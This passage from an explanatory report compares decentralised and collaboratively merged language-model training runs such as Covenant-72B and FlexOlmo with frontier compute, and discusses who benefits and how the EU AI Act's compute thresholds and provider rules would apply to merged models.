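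| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, up to 20 nodes at once | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 and came close to Llama 2 70B with fewer training tokens. This is good evidence that synchronising over the internet doesn't ruin a large model, but it doesn't measure the loss in quality precisely, because the training data and methods also differed. Covenant-72B's last 14 billion tokens included instructions, mathematics and code, which may have helped on some of the tests.

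Consilience scored at about the level of random guessing on MMLU, although it used several times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The test used a checkpoint from Consilience's first run, and its data and training method differed from INTELLECT-1's, so synchronisation may not be the cause of the low score. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and used a similar amount of compute.

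Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it was a modest goal by 2026. Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B in *ImportAI 449* as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a little old-fashioned now.

### Who could join Covenant-72B?

BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous people on home internet connections. But the run expected each of them to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Cruz puts the rental price at about $50 an hour.

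The links were probably also much faster than a home connection. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Based on the compression figures above, one update is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download up to 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The reported time makes sense if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total download speed of about 4 gigabits per second.

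With these resources, participants spent 94.5% of their time computing. At the reported pace, one participant working alone would have needed about three and a half years to process all the training tokens. Seventeen participants, the average number whose updates counted in each round, could do it in about twelve weeks. The actual run took longer and ended slightly short of its goal. Templar's *checkpoint one* gives a launch date of 12 September 2025 and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens.

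### What followed Covenant-72B?

The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. A month after the release, Covenant AI left the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. BlockEden reports that he also sold about $10 million of Bittensor's currency, and that other participants restarted Covenant AI's projects from the open-source code. A collaborative run can therefore continue without its organiser, though the restart needed people with the skill and motivation to take over.

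The successor project, Teutonic, announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026 but doesn't appear to have released a model of that size. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* is a 10-billion-parameter model that came out of an open competition on the same part of the network.

TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* explains the rules of this competition. Contestants submit improved versions of the current model, and the version that best predicts 10,000 samples of text replaces it. Its owner receives all the rewards until someone does better. Contestants don't need to exchange updates, but the system keeps only the winning entry, so it doesn't combine their compute as DiLoCo does.

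Later in 2026, Macrocosmos tested a larger model, Orion-100B, with 100 billion parameters. The company split the model into 16 parts and ran three copies of each, using 48 A100 chips in five US data centres, with one copy per chip. The model trained at about 65% of the speed of a similar setup in one data centre, but the company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost.

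By the usual rule, that took about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train a plain copy of FlexOlmo's seed on one domain. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years. Orion-100B therefore shows that 48 separate chips can train a model this large, but it gives very little evidence of how good the result would be.

Cruz also presents the setup as cheaper to join, because a full copy of the model needs 16 A100s, which rent for about $20 an hour altogether, and a single participant can join with one chip for $1.25 an hour. But a Covenant participant's eight B200s did more than twice as much training computation per hour as those 16 chips. The two runs got about the same amount of computation per dollar.

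Volunteer projects can start with much less. CrowdGPT has published *Crowd-v1*, a design for a model with about 657 million parameters, with random weights that participants plan to train together. They can use a hash to check that they all have the same starting file. The model's listed status is "training-ready", so it is not yet evidence of what volunteers can achieve.

### What does synchronisation demand of the participants?

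| | Periodic synchronisation | Experts trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights or an existing model | A seed that is already trained |
| Contact during training | Every few minutes to every few hours | None |
| Compute behind each trained part | Everyone's | One owner's |
| Effect of a bad contribution | Can damage the shared model in the next round | Confined to one expert until the merge |
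| Late or slow participants | Can delay the others or miss a round | Can finish months later |

In Covenant-72B, the schedule depended on how many people took part. Fewer joined than the organisers had planned, so they held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to make the run last longer. A newcomer must also catch up with the others before contributing. In the Pluralis run, this meant downloading 2.4 GB for a layer, and anyone who fell more than five rounds behind had to start again.

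Open runs also need a way to reject bad updates. In Covenant-72B, a validator took small batches of text and measured the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update. It gave a negative score to updates that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, which suggested the participant had copied someone else's work. The system also scaled every update to a typical size so no single update could dominate the average.

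On average, 24 participants submitted an update in each round and the system used 17 of those updates. Some of the rest failed these checks, but the organisers also kept a few spare participants in case others dropped out. Pluralis had a much weaker defence that only checked that participants were running the right code. Snewin acknowledges that an open run will eventually need stronger protection.

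Covenant-72B's checks work only if the validator can read the data, so they suit public web text but not patient records. Private data also makes a separately trained expert hard to judge, but the coordinator can test the expert after training, when there is time to do so thoroughly and no other participant is waiting.

Exchanging updates therefore suits participants who lack compute and are happy to train on the same public data, while training separate experts suits owners of private data who can manage a modest training run.

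### Spreading one model's experts over several nodes

Some methods train experts separately but still exchange updates. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPES, which trains a single mixture of experts across several nodes. Every node stores the whole model but trains only the shared layers and its own few experts. At each synchronisation, the nodes average the shared layers. Only one node has changed each expert, so the other nodes receive that node's version and no averaging is needed.

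This saves memory because a node needs gradients and other training records only for the weights it changes. For a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 nodes, memory per GPU fell from 55 GB with DiLoCo to 35 GB, which fits on a 48 GB card. With a 7-billion-parameter model on four nodes, each node uploaded 9.8 GB per round instead of 28.6 GB. Each node must still download the other nodes' experts, so total traffic falls by less, about a third for the 2-billion-parameter model.

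A drawback is that each expert learns only from the text its own node processes. To compensate, SPES moves similar experts' weights closer together during the early part of training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens:

| Training method | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|
| One data centre | 50.0 |
| DiLoCo | 49.8 |
| SPES without early merging | 49.0 |
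| SPES | 51.0 |

SPES roughly matched the other methods' scores. The tests used links of 13 to 17 gigabits per second, far faster than a home connection. At 60 megabits per second, uploading 9.8 GB would take 22 minutes each round.

SPES doesn't give data owners what FlexOlmo does. The nodes drew their text at random from one shared collection, so an expert in SPES is a part of the model assigned to one node and has no subject of its own. Zhang and colleagues didn't test nodes with different private data. Participants still have to synchronise regularly, so the method mainly helps groups whose GPUs have too little memory for DiLoCo.

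### Could a synchronised run supply the seed?

A community could use synchronised training to make a seed from public text, and its members could then train private experts separately. Compute is no obstacle at FlexOlmo's scale, because synchronised runs have already used more than its seed did. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B used about eleven times as much as FlexOlmo's seed. These runs produce ordinary transformers, so the methods for training experts should work on them. No published project appears to have tried this combination.

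Covenant-72B already meets several of the conditions for a seed. Covenant AI released the final weights and copies from earlier in training under a licence that permits reuse, and nearly all the training text came from a public collection. One Covenant participant could train a plain copy on another 50 billion tokens in about two months for roughly $71,000.

Running the merged model would be harder. If Covenant-72B's feedforward blocks are about as large as Llama 3-70B's, adding seven experts the way FlexOlmo does would bring the total to roughly 460 billion parameters. Storing them at 16 bits each would take 12 H100s. A smaller seed would be more practical for most groups.

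Groups can also download much stronger models than Covenant-72B for free, so a community would currently gain little by training its own seed unless it needed full control over the data and licence. Training a seed would become more valuable if large developers stopped releasing their weights.

Participants could also cooperate on the reinforcement learning that makes some experts expensive to train. Many machines can generate attempts at problems independently if they regularly download new weights. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is two to five steps old, so slow links cause less delay. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that more than 800 nodes helped train. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. For INTELLECT-3, its next and larger project, the company went back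 to a centralised cluster.

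## How far are collaboratively built models from the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That was about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. FlexOlmo, including its seed, used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the bottom of that range.

The gap in capability can be larger or smaller than the gap in compute, because a developer with better methods gets more capability from the same compute.

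### How fast was the compute gap closing?

Epoch AI also compared computing speeds. The largest active network it found, run by Covenant AI, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A frontier data centre, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could perform about 3 × 10²⁰, or roughly 300 times as many. The network's figure may be too high, because Covenant-72B's reported training pace works out at about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the data centre more than 4,000 times as fast.

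The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 every year, and the time to close it would be

years = log(gap) / log(4).

A 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years by this formula, and Epoch AI estimates five and a half years. But growth seems to have slowed since then. Another 20-fold rise would have taken the record to about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, released in March, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still within Epoch AI's range for 2025.

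Epoch AI thinks that limited internet speed will not prevent much larger training runs, and that recruiting enough chips is the harder problem. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Many of the chips elsewhere probably stand idle at times, but a project can recruit only some of them, and Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate how many.

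Folding@home volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, the network performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation but not a current frontier model.

Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison, because it pays its participants. Its network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train language models, but the same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

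From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the trend could last three to six more years. At 20-fold a year, however, runs would grow that much in only about one to three years, so the trend would end sooner. This strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised projects are unlikely to match the frontier's compute this decade. Even if they did, compressing their updates would make their models somewhat worse.

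### Did the frontier use less compute than outsiders thought?

Newer figures from Anthropic suggest a smaller gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

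The word "most" matters here. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratios below use that figure, Anthropic's limit and the 6 × 10²⁶ implied by Epoch AI's comparison:

| Compute of a frontier model | Compared with Covenant-72B | Compared with FlexOlmo |
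|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁶ (implied by Epoch AI) | 1,300 times | 10,000 times |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's case for Fable 5) | 630 times | 5,000 times |
| 10²⁶ (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 210 times | 1,700 times |

The gap between most Claude models and the largest models trained over the internet is at most about 200-fold. Another company trained Grok 4, so Anthropic's figures don't show that Epoch AI was wrong about it.

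### Why better algorithms may matter more than the ratio

Anthropic's disclosure changed the estimate of compute, but its models are as capable as they were before. If they took less compute than outsiders thought, more of their lead must come from better methods and data. A fairer comparison therefore multiplies two gaps:

effective gap = gap in FLOP × gap in efficiency.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves, ranging from about 2.8-fold to four-fold a year. If it improves three-fold a year, a collaborative project using two-year-old methods needs nine times as much compute to get the same result as one using current methods. A 210-fold gap in FLOP would then be an effective gap of about 1,900-fold.

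机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. This could help collaborative projects, because published methods are free to copy, whereas chips have to be bought or rented. But laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

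Small runs may also benefit less than large ones from the same method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements helped more as training compute grew. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵ FLOP. A run the size of Covenant-72B would fall between these two amounts of compute.

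Finding new methods also takes compute that doesn't appear in the total for the final run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million at FlexOlmo's speed per chip and $2 per H100-hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that presumably went on serving customers. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A large consortium could conceivably pay for one such run, but the research behind it would be much harder to fund.

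### How far behind are the models themselves?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a year later in November 2025, scored 154, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points, or about four months. As a rough estimate, 56 points at that rate would be more than two years of progress. The true figure is probably higher, because the frontier advanced only about half as fast before April 2024.

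It is harder to tell how far merged models are from the frontier, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Morrison and colleagues report tests against recent small models from other developers. The closest outside comparison for FlexOlmo is OLMo-2 7B, which Ai2 released in November 2024. FlexOlmo scored 65.2 on MMLU with the stronger of its two seeds. Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from 2023, scored 65.6 when Covenant AI tested it under different conditions, which suggests that the two models have roughly the same general knowledge.

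The description "7B-scale" also makes these models look more efficient than they are, because the full FlexOlmo uses 20 billion parameters for each token and BAR uses about 24 billion. A fair test would compare them with current open-weight models that have about that many active parameters. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that a merged model is the best choice for the compute it takes to run.

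The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each leading open-weight model and found the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The lag varies with the measure:

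| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis index | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index | Average over time | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | Mozilla's estimate | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these lags are measured between released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's data support this. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, while an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3.

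These short lags are weak evidence about collaboration, because Amazon built Ergo itself and no leading open-weight model appears to be a merger of experts from independent groups.

### Does the seed set a ceiling?

One possible reason merged models are so far behind is that their seeds limit them. On this view, separate experts add knowledge and skills in their own domains, while general ability depends on the seed and on the size of each expert. Adding experts would broaden a model without making it much better at unfamiliar problems.

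Shi and colleagues applied FlexOlmo's method to a seed trained on 1 trillion tokens and to another trained on 4 trillion, which allows a rough test:

| Test | 1T seed | 1T seed with experts | 4T seed | 4T seed with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice sets | 68.4 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Questions with written answers | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.8 | 71.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.0 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
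| Harder exam questions (MMLU Pro) | 27.1 | 30.8 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| College admission tests (AGIEval) | 39.0 | 45.8 | 46.8 | 51.9 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 35.6 | 47.1 | 38.2 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | 8.1 | 50.7 | 17.4 | 51.0 |
| Writing code | 1.0 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 18.9 |

In mathematics, the stronger seed scored twice as high as the weaker one, but the two merged models scored almost the same. Code shows a similar pattern. On the other six tests, the merged model with the stronger seed scored about 3 to 11 points higher. These results match the ceiling argument's prediction that the experts determine the specialist scores and the seed largely determines the rest.

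The reasoning scores fit this pattern less well. Adding experts raised them by 11.5 points with one seed and 14.9 with the other, far more than the 2.6-point difference between the seeds. Training in mathematics or code evidently helped with some problems outside those subjects. The comparison is also imperfect because the first model had three experts and the second had two, the first was tested on 100 questions per subtask and the second on 1,000, and the stronger seed had another 50 billion tokens of training before the merge.

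BAR supports the ceiling argument more clearly. Morrison and colleagues report that adding four experts barely changed the knowledge score (from 28.5 to 28.4) and raised the reasoning score only from 29.8 to 30.8. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics expert's mathematics score by 13.9 points, but its reasoning score fell from 31.2 to 30.8.

But full retraining on all the data together gave 27.0 for knowledge and 31.8 for reasoning, so separate training probably didn't cause the limit. None of the four experts specialised in general knowledge, and 50 billion tokens is far less than the trillions used to train a strong seed.

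The size of the experts could also matter because merging by router gives the model more feedforward blocks to choose from but no more layers than the seed has. Kumaresan found that one 1.4-billion-parameter model beat three merged 410-million-parameter experts, which is consistent with such a limit, although the larger model also used more compute.

The strongest evidence against a fixed ceiling comes from OpenAI's models. Kaplan compared their pretraining loss, where lower is better, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reports:

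| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their general capability differed by 22 points. Kaplan attributes such jumps to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower capability score.

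A seed's pretraining therefore doesn't determine how capable the final model can be. But these gains came from one company's post-training, and BAR's much smaller runs produced no comparable rise in general reasoning. In practice, the seed may still limit the final model for a group that can afford only short training runs.

### What if the seed is already strong?

If general ability comes mostly from the seed, a community can start from the best open-weight model and add only what it lacks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. A merged model built on such a seed would be useful even if the experts improved it in only a few subjects.

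Its lag in general ability would be roughly

seed's lag at release + time to train and merge the experts.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, so a group that took three months to build on it would finish about five months behind. In subjects where the group's members have data that no one else has, their model could be ahead of every closed model.

Strong seeds are hard to use because they are very large. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Training a plain copy on 50 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $29,000 at FlexOlmo's speed and price. But at 16 bits each, the weights alone take up 2.2 terabytes, which would fill 28 H100s, and training needs more memory than that. The eight-chip server that could train a FlexOlmo expert couldn't load the model. Participants could compress the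 seed or train low-rank adapters, but that would be a different method from the one Shi and colleagues tested.

Developers of strong models also tend to withhold their training data, and FlexOlmo's router tuning and BAR both use such data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

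It is also unclear how much experts would add to a seed this good. FlexOlmo's average gain fell only slightly with the stronger seed, from 10.9 points to 9.7, but Kumaresan's experts added almost nothing to a fully trained 1B model. No one appears to have published a merge of independently trained experts at frontier scale. DeepSeek-V4 comes closest, but a single company trained its specialists and distilled them into one model.

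An experiment could separate the two arguments. Researchers would take several seeds from one family, varying in size and training length, and add the same experts to each. They would also train each seed jointly on the same data with the same compute. They would then test all the resulting models on the experts' own subjects, and on general reasoning and long tasks that no expert was trained for.

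If the seed model limits general performance, the general scores should rise with better seeds and barely change as researchers add experts. The case for starting from a strong open-weight model depends on the specialist scores. If the experts' gains persist as the seeds improve, a community could expect to beat the best open-weight model in its own subjects. Its members might as well use that model unchanged if the gains shrink towards zero.

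Repeating the test with a seed like Ergo would show whether the result holds near the frontier. The data would have to be private, because a strong seed has probably already trained on public text like that in FlexOlmo's simulated datasets. Experts trained on such text would therefore seem less useful than experts trained on a hospital's or a bank's data. At the earlier estimate of $22,000 per expert, adding seven experts to a 32-billion-parameter seed would cost about $150,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

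## What does this mean for who can build capable AI, and for regulation?

Separate training lets many more organisations contribute to a language model, but so far it hasn't let many more build a strong one from scratch. An organisation with a few thousand dollars can train an expert, but it still needs a seed model that someone else has paid for. The benefits therefore go mainly to organisations that have something the available seed models lack.

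### Who gains?

Holders of scarce data have the most to gain. A hospital, bank or news archive can contribute to a shared model without handing over its files, and in FlexOlmo's design it can also withdraw. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists private data as one area where decentralised methods may have an advantage over ordinary training. Its examples are conversations, car telemetry and CCTV recordings, and it adds that organisations in different countries could cooperate without sending data across borders.

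However, the holder of data is often not the person it describes. Letting the owner of a CCTV recording train on it locally does not in itself benefit the people in it, and an expert can memorise part of its training data. The owner's advantage also shrinks when others have similar data. The holder of a country's only archive of court records can set its own conditions, but a project can easily replace one of twenty hospitals with similar files.

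Speakers of smaller languages could gain too. According to Ai2, Danish Foundation Models assumes that models for these languages will fall behind unless groups outside the large companies work on them. Kumaresan's Yoruba expert made the merged model much better at predicting Yoruba text when the router worked, so an expert can improve a model a lot when the seed hardly knows the language. But better text prediction doesn't yet make a useful Yoruba assistant, and the Danish researchers trained their strongest model centrally.

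For public institutions and university groups, the main change is that taking part costs less. Many could afford to train one expert. A university group could contribute its expert to a working model, though the expert would inherit the seed model's vocabulary, gaps and faults. A ministry could run a compressed version of the merged model on its own hardware, without sending documents to an outside company.

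### Who gains little?

Training experts separately offers little to anyone who needs a frontier-level seed and can't obtain one. Suppose a company wants a model that can work on a large software project for a day. An expert could add knowledge of the company's own code, but in most of FlexOlmo's tests general ability depended on the seed. This dependence is currently only a small disadvantage, because groups can download seeds that are only months behind the frontier.

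Building a model from separately trained experts would cost much more if developers stopped releasing weights. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could become especially significant in that case, as another route to capable models. Separate training alone wouldn't be enough, because a community would first have to train a seed model by exchanging updates, and such runs have used far less compute than frontier developers' runs.

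Groups that have plenty of chips but only public data also gain little, and would do better to join a synchronised run.

Large developers can use the same methods. Kryś and colleagues expect them to quickly adopt any useful advance in decentralised training. They also expect leading companies to spread training over several of their own data centres when one site can't get enough electricity, which would reinforce their lead. The publisher of a popular seed also gains influence, because it sets the licence and decides when to release a successor.

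### Will this keep AI out of a few hands?

Sewon Min, who led the FlexOlmo research, told Ai2 that decentralised training is becoming a practical necessity. As frontier models get more expensive, Min considers such methods critical to preventing AI's benefits from being "consolidated in just a few hands".

This hope is reasonable for data, since an owner who contributes an expert keeps the files and can leave. The evidence is weaker for the model as a whole, because one organisation made FlexOlmo's seed and released the merged model. Spreading the benefits would also require giving contributors a say in how the model develops and who may use it, which no published merger of separate experts has done.

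The Decentralization Research Center makes a more limited claim in its October 2026 map of alternatives to concentrated AI, which draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. The center found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working systems exist everywhere else. It concluded that the alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier.

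Merged models fit this description fairly well. A Danish hospital could benefit from a model that handles Danish records well, even if it does badly at advanced mathematics. But the map is better evidence that alternatives exist than that they serve users well, because the interviewees build or study these alternatives and the builders wrote the three case studies. A project that doesn't train at frontier scale can also still depend on such training, if its seed model comes from a company that does.

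### Does oversight depend on large training sites?

Some policy researchers worry that capable AI could spread too widely for governments to track. Kryś and colleagues note that large data centres are useful for oversight because they are easy to detect and belong to a few owners. They distinguish two ways training could move out of a single large site. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central organisation is in charge.

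Both could make it easier for a developer to divide a large run into jobs that each look too small to regulate. Decentralised training could also give many more people access to powerful models. If a network of equals trained and ran a model together, there might be nobody who could shut it down or be held responsible for it. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, such as less concentrated power, and take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall.

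Separately trained experts don't fit either definition well. Many parties supply the chips and nobody supervises the training, but a regulator can approach the organisation that publishes the seed and the one that merges the experts. This becomes harder once the seed and experts are all public, because anyone can then merge them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think the fears about oversight are overstated. They argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if the training is spread across many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and firms that rent out chips know who their large customers are. New data centres and the cables between them are also hard to build in secret.

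The point about cables matters less for experts that don't communicate during training, but the point about chips applies to any method. Kryś and colleagues agree that developers still need as much compute as before, and they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. They estimate that startups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, aiming to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was closer in capability to Llama 2 70B. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost more than those startups had raised in total.

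The reassurance may not last. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, which could let companies do more of their training at smaller sites. Anthropic's recent figures also suggest that some frontier models take less compute than outsiders thought. At FlexOlmo's speed per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100 days on about 36,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of what the largest data centres hold. More organisations could manage that than the dozen Heim and Pilz had in mind, but it is still far beyond a group of universities.

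Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. A merged model adds little general danger if people can already download a stronger one. An expert model trained on specialised, hazardous knowledge that public models lack could be an exception. It might need very little compute, so rules that apply only to large training runs wouldn't cover it.

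### When small parts add up to a regulated model

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Consider an invented case. One organisation trains a seed with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Twenty others each use 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train an expert. The total is

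9 × 10²⁴ + 20 × 3 × 10²³ = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

so the merged model is above the line although no participant crosses it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover such mergers. When a developer merges or averages weights, or starts from existing ones, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the total. Since the experts all started from one seed, the natural reading is to count the seed's training compute once. Adding up twenty complete models, each including the seed's training, would give a misleading total of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

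The total also depends on how the developer combines the experts. In distillation, the compute used to train the teachers doesn't count towards the student's total. It is unclear how the rule applies to designs such as KALAVAI, which mix the outputs of complete models without combining their weights. Regulators could treat the result as one model or as a system of several.

Compute is a rough guide to what a merged model can do. A budget of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP spread over twenty subjects probably produces less general ability than a single training run of that size. The European Commission lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The threshold is therefore a reasonable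 trigger for closer examination, but tests of the merged model should count for more in the final decision.

The threshold may also be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it.

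No language model merged from separately trained experts is known to have come near the threshold. FlexOlmo would need about 3,600 more experts of the same size to reach it. The hypothetical case would also be expensive, because each expert would cost about $520,000 at FlexOlmo's speed and price.

A lower threshold matters more to small projects. If training a language model took more than 10²³ FLOP, the European Commission generally treats it as general-purpose, which makes it subject to the Act's basic duties for such models. FlexOlmo's main version took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, but the version with the stronger seed took about 1.7 × 10²³, which would put it above the threshold.

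### Who counts as the provider?

The Act puts these duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The duties apply even if the provider gives the model away. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules, the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone modifies a model. The Commission tried to fill this gap with its guidelines.

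The European Commission usually regards the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, though in some cases the provider may be the consortium. A website that only stores the files for download is not the provider. If the seed's publisher organises the project and others train experts on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the publisher's model.

Under a separate rule, someone who independently modifies another organisation's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change usually counts as significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Each expert in the invented case took about 3% of the seed's training compute, so none of the twenty owners would normally become a provider.

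The coordinator's position is less clear. If its modification includes all the experts, the figures are:

| Experts merged | Experts' compute as a share of the seed's | Total compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 4 | 13% | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 11 | 37% | 1.23 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 67% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

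With four to ten experts, the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the coordinator wouldn't count as its provider under the one-third criterion. The rule for joint projects would close this gap if the Commission applied it to a group that started from someone else's seed model, but the Commission's examples don't cover that case.

A later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office suggests that responsibility may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system, according to the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Both factors point to the coordinator if it assembles and runs the merged model.

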